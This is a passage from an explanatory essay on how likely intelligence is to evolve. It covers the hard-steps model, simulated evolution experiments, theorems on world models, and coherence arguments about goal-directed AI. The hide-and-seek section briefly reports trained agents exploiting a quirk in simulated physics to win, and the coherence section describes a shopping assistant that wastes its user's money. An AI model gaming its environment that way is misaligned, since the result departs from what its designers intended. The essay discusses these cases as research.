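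But we can't determine the number of hard steps precisely from a single planet, although we can rule out hundreds. Different researchers have since proposed four steps, or five to six, and one found that as many as twelve would be statistically acceptable. In a letter to the journal Inference, Hanson gives a range of roughly two to ten.

### How rare would that make us?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) chose particular steps and estimated how long each should be expected to take, rather than assuming that certain steps were hard and estimating how many there were. Their main version had four steps: the origin of life, which they dated to 3.8 billion years ago; the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), 1.8 billion years ago; sexual reproduction, 1.2 billion years ago; and human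 intelligence with language, at the present. They took Earth's habitable span to have begun 4.2 billion years ago and to last 5.2 billion years in total.

To reflect near-total ignorance, they first assumed that each step's expected time could lie anywhere between the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion billion years, with every tenfold range equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a success.

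| Chance of completing all four steps in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using them |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71 per cent | 11 per cent |

On these assumptions, there is an 89 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of producing intelligence. If so, we might be alone in the observable universe.

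This result depends on both the dates and the starting assumptions. The dates exclude most of the fast values, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. They don't exclude the slow values, however extreme. So most of what remains is the slow end of a range that the researchers chose. If they had assumed that no step has an expected time above about 10 billion years, they would have found that the chance of intelligence was as likely to be above 1 in 100 as below it.

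Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unreasonably strict, because a step that needs many independent changes to come together by chance can easily have an expected time longer than the age of the universe. This is true, and it is a reason to allow for enormous waiting times, but it isn't evidence that evolution faced them.

The result also depends on intelligent life elsewhere needing similar steps. Sagan's argument that there are many routes to intelligence casts doubt on this. The researchers reply that if much easier routes existed, most civilisations would have taken one, so we should expect our own history to have followed an easier route.

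Some discoveries would change their estimate. If biologists found a form of life on Earth that had started separately from ours, the origin of life could not be astronomically unlikely. Evidence that life began within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would have a similar effect.

The model also predicts that something makes planets around red dwarfs unsuitable for complex life. Red dwarfs are small, dim stars that last for about a trillion years. If their planets were as hospitable as Earth, the extra time would make each planet at least 10,000 times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence, and it would be strange to find ourselves orbiting the Sun.

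### Were there any hard steps?

Carter's argument assumes that nothing else delayed us. He wrote that it was hard to think of any particular reason why we should have arrived so late. The geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues think there are several reasons in Earth's history. Their paper *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps.

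They examine the five candidates that other researchers suggest most often, all of which seem to have happened only once. For each, they ask when Earth first had the necessary conditions.

| Candidate hard step | Condition that may have delayed it |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilising meteorite impacts, at some point between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Possibly seas below about 70 °C, or enough land and fresh water |
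| Eukaryotic cells | A trace of oxygen, available by about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Multicellular animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of today's oxygen level, reached at a disputed date |
| *Homo sapiens* | At least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, reached reliably 420 to 400 million years ago |

By this estimate, people could have breathed Earth's air reliably for only roughly the last 9 per cent of the planet's history. Open fires need even more oxygen, nearly 88 per cent of today's level. If photosynthesis and geology determined when oxygen rose, humans may have arrived late because there was too little oxygen earlier, not because their evolution required great luck.

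The other main reason for thinking the candidate steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. One is that a step happened several times, but only one of the resulting lineages left traces we can recognise. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. But a small group of amoebas took in different photosynthetic bacteria only about 90 to 140 million years ago, and some biologists now regard these as early-stage chloroplasts. We know of just three such amoeba species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned about them.

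The other explanation is that the first lineage to take a step prevented later ones from repeating it. Bacteria that were already good at photosynthesis could have outcompeted any newcomer with an inefficient early version. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, then filled the air with it, so life could no longer start in the same way.

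Humans may have blocked their rivals too. Researchers still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction. But Neanderthals were close relatives who had inherited the results of almost all the same steps, so their survival would have been little evidence of how likely those steps were.

Mills and colleagues say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model. Their proposal removes Carter's main reason for believing in hard steps, but it doesn't show that every step was easy. Oxygen allowed large-brained animals to evolve but did not make them evolve, and another 400 million years passed before humans appeared. If the rise of oxygen was itself unlikely, there would still be a hard step, in geology instead of biology.

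Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen idea. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed. This made fast steps look more likely, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still fell on chances below one in 10¹², because the dates could not exclude very slow steps.

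Telescopes may eventually help settle this question. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, such atmospheres should be rare, even if simple life is widespread.

### Replies to the alternative

Hanson responded in the blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, updated in February 2025. He argues that hard steps would explain why the major steps are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, and why the gaps between them are about as long as the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable. He grants that any one step could instead have waited for the right conditions, but thinks the overall pattern would then be a remarkable coincidence.

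The point about the remaining time is the stronger half of this reply. The alternative doesn't explain why oxygen took a large part of Earth's habitable span to build up, rather than a hundredth of it or a hundred times as long. Mills and colleagues answer that other planets may change faster or slower than Earth. If slow planets are common, many will become uninhabitable before intelligence can evolve, and a selection effect like Carter's applies again.

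The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. The gaps between the five candidates differ by a factor of only two or three, but Carter's model predicts equal gaps only on average across many planets. Under the model, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the longest of the four gaps would be no more than three times the shortest, so Earth's history is, if anything, more regular than hard steps would lead us to expect.

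Hanson also asks why we see no civilisations spreading through space if no step on the way to human-level technology is improbable. Something would then have to stop nearly all of them later. Mills and colleagues find the lack of evidence less puzzling, because astronomers have searched for only a tiny fraction of the possible signals.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) defends hard steps on different grounds. It argues that two transitions were hard because of their structure: the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, but a cell builds the machinery that reads its genes from instructions in those same genes, so the code and the machinery had to develop together. The researchers see a similar circle in language. They use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of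 evolutionary paths leads through such a transition, and that populations that stray from these paths tend to get stuck.

This gives a reason why a step might be hard, which Carter's timing argument does not. It is also close to Carter's original suggestion that the hard steps were the genetic code and a late breakthrough in the brain. But Prokopenko and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and a narrow path is not necessarily an unlikely one if natural selection has billions of years and enormous populations to find it.

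### What the selection effect cannot hide

Our past must include every trait our ancestors needed to become intelligent, however unlikely it was, but it need not include other traits. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to find their way by sound. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. Since we didn't need bats to exist ourselves, finding them here favours the 100 per cent figure by 100 to one under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

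Crows and octopuses are clever animals outside our own line of descent. We would be here even if they were not clever, so their abilities are evidence that good problem-solving is not extremely hard to evolve from the simple nervous system of the ancestor we share with them.

In a set of slides, Shulman lists several possibilities that this evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from the level of crows or chimpanzees, or there may be a hard step in between. The shared ancestor may, by great luck, have had a type of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The brains of crows and octopuses might also work in a way that cannot be scaled up to human level, just as a chess program cannot easily be turned into a general thinker.

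The absence of a second technological species on Earth is only weak evidence that the last stretch to intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to become intelligent may block the rest. Humans have already caused many extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If this is typical, nearly every civilisation will be alone on its planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

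The timing of evolutionary steps is also still partly informative, despite the selection effect. If there were four hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other three should be scattered at random over the previous 4.2 billion years. The chance that any of those three fell within the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4 per cent. The human lineage may therefore have taken one hard step in that period, but it almost certainly did not take several.

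This reasoning applies to steps that get repeated chances to occur. Shulman and Bostrom describe a kind of bad luck that it doesn't cover. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most living planets, but that few designs can be extended to human-level intelligence, and that whichever design comes first crowds out the others. Most planets would then be permanently stuck with a design that can't reach human level. On the lucky planets, evolution would run at an ordinary pace and could produce many clever animals, all descended from the ancestor that happened to have the right design.

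## Has simulated evolution produced intelligence?

Simulated evolution has produced simple forms of learning, but no published experiment has started with simple programs and ended with anything close to general intelligence. Simulations are still useful because, unlike Earth's history, they can be repeated. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, recommend studying artificial minds partly because behaviour leaves few fossils. Simulations also avoid the observation selection effect, since researchers can record the result whether or not intelligence evolves.

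A typical simulation starts with a population of computer programs or neural networks. The computer runs them all, copies the more successful ones, randomly changes some of the copies, and repeats the cycle. Success may mean a high score on a task the researchers chose, or making more copies than rivals in a limited space. Researchers can run the same population hundreds of times, change one condition at a time, and record every ancestor.

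### Digital organisms that learn

In a system called Avida, each digital organism is a short program that can reproduce. Grabowski (2009) described Avida organisms that evolved a simple memory, which let them use past experience to guide their actions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether organisms could evolve the ability to learn what a signal meant.

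Each organism started at one end of a trail of nutrients and could read a number from the square it was on. One number always meant "straight on", and another always meant that the organism had left the trail. Two more numbers meant "turn left" and "turn right", but the computer chose these at random for each organism. An organism therefore couldn't inherit the meanings of the turn signals, but it could work them out from one mistake and use them for the rest of its life. Stephens's theory predicts that evolution favours learning over instinct in these conditions.

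The first organism could only reproduce. Up to 3,600 of its descendants competed for space. Those that followed the trail better had offspring that ran faster and so reproduced sooner. The researchers ran 50 populations in each of four environments, which differed in how the trails began.

| Start of the trail | Runs that evolved organisms able to finish | Finishing runs that used learning |
|---|---|---|
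| First turn always right | 18 of 50 | 3 |
| First turn always left, second always right | 13 of 50 | 5 |
| First two turns predictable from the number of "straight on" squares before them | 23 of 50 | 3 |
| First two turns unpredictable | 0 of 50 | 0 |

Learning evolved in about 7 per cent of the 200 runs, including a few whose organisms learned but didn't finish. In the unpredictable environment, no organism got past the first turn, although learning would have been just as useful there. In the other three environments, organisms could first evolve fixed responses to the predictable turns, and their descendants could build on these. So learning may not evolve even when Stephens's conditions make it worthwhile.

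Most of the organisms that finished relied on a reflex. They turned the same way at every signal, and if this took them off the trail, they stepped back and tried the other way. They never learned from their mistakes but still scored about 80 per cent of the maximum, compared with 97 to 99 per cent for the best learners. Pontes and colleagues suggest that the reflex often worked well enough to leave learning with little extra benefit, much as egg recognition does for reed warblers. A short program that makes mistakes can also reproduce faster than a long one that makes fewer.

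A lack of benefit is probably not the whole explanation. In a later experiment, a single mutation turned the reflex into learning in one lineage and raised the score from 81 to 98 per cent. The mutation had this effect only because the organism's ancestors had for many generations carried unused instructions for storing a signal in memory. Other lineages may never have had all the necessary parts at the same time. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) have since replayed evolution in Avida, as Blount did with Lenski's bacteria, to study how earlier mutations prepare the way for learning.

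In that later experiment's 900 runs, the two turn signals swapped meanings near the end of the trail. Organisms evolved some ability to relearn the signals in only 18 runs, or 2 per cent. In 10 of these, they could relearn any number of times, although their ancestors had experienced only one swap per lifetime. Selection for a narrow task had produced a slightly broader ability. In the first experiment, where the signals never swapped, some lineages evolved the ability to relearn and then lost it.

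The researchers traced the ancestry of 21 populations that had evolved learning. All had evolved movement first, then sensing, then reflexes, and finally learning. After seeing a few of these histories, someone could have predicted the order of the stages, but any particular run was unlikely to reach learning.

### An arms race in hide-and-seek

Competition can create new problems for agents to solve without researchers designing each one. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. They used reinforcement learning rather than evolution, adjusting neural network parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. The hiders earned a reward while they were all out of sight and a penalty when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the reverse. Agents could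 move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but earned no reward for doing so.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps out of reach. By about 380 million games, the seekers had found a quirk in the simulated physics that let them ride on top of a box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

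Each team's progress made new skills useful to the other, and the researchers hadn't expected the box-riding. But they had supplied the boxes, the ramps and the ability to lock them, and the agents still needed hundreds of millions of games. The skills carried over only partly when the researchers tested the agents on five other tasks in a similar simulated world, including counting objects and building to a plan. Earlier training in hide-and-seek gave a clear advantage on only three.

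### Why not reward intelligence directly?

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, explains why selecting the most intelligent programs would probably fail to evolve intelligence. He uses an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligent bacteria by selecting those that do best on an IQ test. All the bacteria would fail equally badly, so their scores wouldn't show which ones to select. The test would become informative only once something had about the intelligence of a child.

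A score can also reward changes that lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In some runs, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. In others, the researchers used novelty search, which ignored the goal and rewarded networks whose robots finished far from where others had finished.

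The harder maze had dead ends that led towards the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. This created a fitness valley for networks rewarded for closeness to the goal. Selecting for closeness solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39.

Novelty search worked because the maze was enclosed. To keep finishing in new places, the robots had to get better at avoiding walls, and eventually one of them reached the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could finish somewhere new by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 when the search rewarded closeness to the goal.

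An organism's possible behaviours are probably more like the open space than the enclosed maze, so a search for novelty alone could run for a very long time without producing intelligence. Clune also doubts that novelty is enough. He points out that organisms on Earth found new ways of life and also competed to be good at them.

Lehman and Stanley's criticism of direct goals applies more widely than their alternative, novelty search. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful the score is for finding a way to reach it. Clune gives the example of the microwave oven, which came from radar technology. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would probably not have led to it. In a set of slides, Stanley describes an image of a skull that people bred by choosing pictures they found interesting. A program that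 rewarded similarity to the skull got terrible results even after 30,000 generations, because the pictures that had led to the skull did not look like skulls.

Natural selection avoids this problem because it has no distant goal. Our ancestors only had to reproduce as worms, fish or apes, however little they resembled intelligent humans.

### Worlds that run out of new problems

Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers call a process open-ended if it can keep producing new things indefinitely. Most simulated worlds soon stop producing anything very new. Clune attributes this to their surroundings, which are fixed even when the agents in them compete. For example, programs that play Go against themselves can become extraordinarily good at Go, but they will never learn to drive or write poetry that way.

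Competition can also stall before agents have learned all they could from their world. Lehman and Stanley list three ways this happens: both sides may settle on mediocre strategies, they may keep returning to old strategies that beat the latest ones, or one side may get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from losing.

On Earth, organisms are part of one another's surroundings, so each new species can create opportunities for others. Cheetahs can live by hunting gazelles, and microbes can live in cheetahs. Clune and his colleagues tried to imitate this with a program called POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated robots that run them. POET makes small changes to existing courses and keeps a new one only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. It also tries out robots from one course on others. When a robot was stuck with a poor way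 of running on its own course, a better one that had evolved on another course often replaced it.

POET could vary only the hills, gaps and stumps on its courses, so no robot would ever have to open a door or play chess. Clune proposes using neural networks to generate a much wider range of environments, but says he does not know what score should guide the networks. A score that rewards only difficulty, for example, may produce courses that are impossible to finish.

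Like Moravec and Chalmers, Clune is encouraged that evolution produced human intelligence, and the same selection effect weakens his argument. He also acknowledges that natural evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation. Even a simulation that copied its principles perfectly might therefore fail to produce intelligence in any feasible number of attempts.

### Programs that copy themselves

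The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks intelligence arises much more readily. He told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that it "comes along with life and is selected for in the same way". His argument starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the mid-twentieth century that a machine that can build a copy of itself from coded instructions must be a kind of computer. Once such machines exist, each can benefit from predicting what the others will do.

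*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-copying programs could arise without a designer. The experiment started with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as "copy this byte" or "repeat". The computer repeatedly joined two randomly chosen programs, ran them as one, and separated them again. The programs changed as they ran because they could overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers did not give the programs a task or score them.

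Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. In a related experiment using the instructions of a real computer chip, more efficient self-copiers later replaced the early ones.

The outcome depended heavily on the programming language. In one language, self-copiers took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In another, SUBLEQ, none appeared even after billions of program runs, although SUBLEQ can express any computation. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long, which they suspect is too long to arise by chance. They also found none in a variant of SUBLEQ in which a self-copier needs only 25 bytes.

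*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, found that self-copiers needed interaction between programs to spread, but that interaction was not an especially good way of discovering them. The 2024 study had detected self-copiers only once they had taken over, but the new study could test individual programs. Interacting programs produced the first self-copier after about 5 million tests on average. Without interaction, completely random strings took 29 million, but random strings with a higher proportion of useful bytes took as few as 94,000. Even when the researchers changed only about one byte in 100 at a time, the best mix of bytes took about 990,000 tests.

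Results from Knierim and colleagues weaken one possible argument from the experiment to intelligence. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book argues that living things become more complex by merging, and that partners have to model each other. The team looked for similar merging in their system by tracking when separate pieces of code were first copied together. When they severely limited such combinations, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The researchers still believe that combining genetic material is important in biology, but no longer consider these program interactions a good model of it.

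Neither study reports programs that learn or solve unfamiliar problems. Self-copying can be so simple that a single byte does it in one of the 2024 study's languages. An intelligent program isn't likely to evolve just because a system can run any program and so could, in principle, run an intelligent one. Avida's language can also express any computation, yet even simple learning rarely evolved there. The claim that self-copying leads to intelligence therefore still depends on Agüera y Arcas's argument about prediction, which is open to the same objection about bacteria that Mayr made to Sagan.

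### Evolution with a language model

Some recent systems replace random mutation with suggestions from a language model, a neural network that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write computer programs. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A user provides a starting program and an automatic test that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some of the best programs so far, with instructions to improve them. It then tests the results and keeps the promising ones for later rounds.

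AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models it was using. Selection contributed to these successes. In the developers' tests, AlphaEvolve got worse results when it always started from the original program instead of building on earlier improvements, and also when it used only a smaller language model.

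ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that Sakana AI released in September 2025, tried only about 150 programs before finding a slightly better way than AlphaEvolve's to pack 26 circles into a square. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to develop in 2025, repeatedly rewrote the code of a programming assistant. This raised the assistant's success rate on a set of real software problems from 20 to 50 per cent without changing the language model inside it. The system kept many earlier versions to build on, including some that were not the best at the time, and it did worse when it could build only on the latest one. This supports Lehman and Stanley's point that the way to a good solution may lead through unpromising ones.

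These systems show that selection can accomplish a great deal when an intelligent source supplies the variations. A language model can change several parts of a program at once so that they work together, which lets it cross in one step what would be a fitness valley for random mutation. Its suggestions also draw on what people have written about programming and mathematics. The language models had already acquired their abilities, mainly through gradient descent on text written by people, so the success of these systems is not evidence that random variation and selection would produce intelligence by themselves.

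## What must a system contain if it succeeds at many tasks?

Evolution, real or simulated, often produces a simple substitute for intelligence, such as the turning reflex of the Avida organisms. Some theorists have asked whether any system that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain certain knowledge, however the system came to exist. If so, no substitute that lacks this knowledge could do equally well.

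The main candidate is a world model, which is information inside a system that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one, because "the world is its own best model". A robot has little need to remember where a chair is if it can see the chair when it gets there. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central map to plan from. Each robot ran several simple activities side by side, and each activity linked the robot's sensors directly to its movements.

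The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem using a narrow definition, under which an agent has a world model if it contains roughly correct probabilities for what each action will lead to in each situation.

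### What an agent's bets reveal

The theorem is about an agent in a simplified environment with a limited number of possible states. The agent always knows which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step, or to reach it eventually. The number of sub-goals, n, measures the goal's length. Goals can also offer alternatives. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

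The agent is allowed a failure rate, δ, which measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 50 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

The proof shows how an observer could work out the probabilities just by giving the agent either-or goals and watching what it does first. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The observer doesn't know this figure. The observer tells the robot to do one of two things:

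- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot can press only one button first, so its choice is a prediction about how often the door will open. The observer repeats the request with different values of k.

| k | Chance of success after green | Chance of success after red |
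|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 6 | 35 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 7 | 62 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 8 | 85 per cent | 15 per cent |

The best possible robot presses red when k is 6 or less and green when k is 7 or more. It switches at seven openings out of ten, so the observer can estimate that the door opens 70 per cent of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. It could press the wrong button and stay within that failure rate only if the two buttons had nearly equal chances of success, such as 52 and 48 per cent.

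More pushes give a more precise estimate. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for what happens next, and the button takes one more. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 for goals with 201. The observer could reconstruct how the whole environment behaves by repeating the procedure for every action in every state. The agent's choices must therefore contain this information, whether the agent is an animal, a neural network or something else.

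Even a poor agent needs a good model if its goals are long enough. An agent that did only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on goals with 2,001 sub-goals would also have to know the probability to within 0.05. Rare events are an exception. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals with 201 sub-goals could be wrong by a factor of four about the probability of something that happens once in 1,000 tries.

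### Looking only one step ahead

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose the robot's only task is to choose whichever of two buttons is more likely to open a door at the next step. It only needs to learn which button is better, not whether their chances of working are 90 and 80 per cent or 9 and 8 per cent.

Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing definite about the probabilities from an agent like this, even if it always makes the best choice. The two buttons might work equally well, in which case either choice would be the best possible, whether the buttons worked every time or hardly ever. The robot's behaviour would therefore fit any probability.

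Brooks's robots may have been closer to this case than to agents pursuing the theorem's long goals. A robot can avoid a chair by reacting to what is in front of it now, and these robots did not have to complete dozens of sub-goals in a set order. So the theorem allows a lot of useful behaviour without a world model, and an agent does not need one if optimisation rewards only its immediate reactions.

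### Less than perfect knowledge

The theorem assumes that an agent can see everything in its environment, whereas animals and robots see only part of theirs. It also covers only agents that always respond to the same situation in the same way. In February 2026, Cifuentes removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Agents that act partly at random must still contain a world model if their failure rate is below 50 per cent. Above that rate, an agent could toss a coin to decide which button to press. It would choose the better button half the time, so it would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

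The result for agents with limited sight is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The robot could wander at random until it had pushed the door ten times. With no time limit, this works as well as any other method. The robot needs knowledge only to choose which button to press at the start.

As Cifuentes points out, this depends on how the goals are worded. They refer to what really happens in the environment, so the robot could achieve one without knowing it had. If goals referred only to what the robot can detect, a robot that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door. A time limit might also make the result false, because random wandering is slow. Animals usually have to act on what they can detect, and before they starve, so it isn't clear how much of the extension applies to them.

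In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent chooses its actions using only the current state and the goal, and is not perfect, its failure rate eventually exceeds any fixed level below 100 per cent as goals get longer. Small losses can build up over a long sequence. An agent that did 99 per cent as well as possible on each of 500 sub-goals in a row would do less than 1 per cent as well as possible on the whole sequence.

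Lu and colleagues conclude that a capable agent will have an accurate model of some parts of its world and may be badly wrong about others. When a program shops online, for example, its success may depend on a few steps, such as logging in and choosing the right version of a product. It can misjudge what most other links on the site would do and still complete the purchase. The theorem of Richens and colleagues fits this conclusion fairly well, because an observer needs only a small set of goals to estimate each probability. An agent that does well on goals involving a door must therefore know about that door, even if it is wrong about other things.

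Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with an average error of about 0.03 for agents that had learned from 10,000 steps of experience, and about 0.16 for those that had learned from 500. But the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not whether an agent would acquire one without being built to.

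### Having a model without using it

A system can contain the information in a world model without ever using it to predict anything. For example, an insurance company might have a list of prices for insuring different kinds of houses. A careful reader could use the prices to estimate how likely each kind of house is to burn down, but looking up a price doesn't involve predicting fires.

An agent could work in the same way. A robot that looked up the best button for each value of k in a prewritten table would pass the observer's test for the door. It would contain the probability in the theorem's sense, but would never imagine pushing the door or compare possible futures. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or whether it plans.

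A table is less plausible for a truly general agent because of the size it would need. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so no physical table could cover them all. An agent that handled goals nobody had prepared it for would have to work out its answers, and planning with a model is an obvious way to do that. This is a reason to expect planning, but it isn't part of the theorem. Researchers have to look inside a particular neural network to find out whether it plans.

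Brooks argued against robots that build an internal picture of the world and reason from it. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent does well on long goals, its behaviour must carry certain information. The behaviour could carry that information even if the agent had no such picture, so the theorem counts less against Brooks than it first appears to.

### Must a capable agent have consistent goals?

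An agent also needs a way to choose between the outcomes it predicts. A set of results known as coherence arguments describes what its preferences must be like for it to avoid needless losses.

Suppose someone will pay a pound to swap tea for coffee, another pound to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. After three swaps they have the tea they started with and are three pounds poorer. Their preferences are circular, so anyone who offers the right trades can take their money.

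An agent can avoid such traps by maximising expected utility. It gives each outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey a few rules will act as if it were doing this. One of the rules forbids circular preferences.

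According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility must be following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. A very capable agent would presumably avoid dominated strategies, so it would act as if it had a utility function. Some writers on AI have concluded that advanced systems will be goal-directed, meaning they will consistently steer the world towards particular outcomes.

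The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects to this last step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. We can therefore predict nothing about what an advanced system will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

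The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, assumed that an agent can compare any two options, but real agents may not be able to. Someone might be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, even with a £100 bonus for choosing music.

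Such a person might swap music with the bonus for medicine, and then swap medicine for music without the bonus, which would leave them £100 worse off. They can avoid this sure loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down, even though no single utility function describes their preferences.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that an argument can show some kinds of behaviour to be more likely without ruling any out. The agent's actual preferences matter, not those an observer could invent to excuse its behaviour. In one example, an automated assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, for a membership with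 morning classes they can't attend.

If the assistant is supposed to get good memberships and save money, it is wasting a dollar a week, although an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. Its makers have a reason to correct it, it may have a reason to correct itself, and a rival assistant without the fault might replace it. Grace expects corrections like these to leave an agent with much the same aims, which it pursues more effectively because it wastes less.

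This is a good answer to Shah's twitching creature, which would probably not survive competition or correction. Grace claims only that the pressure exists, and doesn't know how strong it is. People still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adds that an agent may need to be somewhat goal-directed already before the pressure can make it more goal-directed.

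The strength of the pressure also depends on the environment. An animal with circular preferences among three foods would waste effort only when it met them in certain orders. If that seldom happened, a mutation that removed the circularity would have a tiny selective advantage and would almost always disappear by chance.

### No free lunch

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem in their case for specialisation, but that theorem concerns average performance over all possible problems of a given size. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods have the same average performance over these problems, as long as they never try the same option twice.

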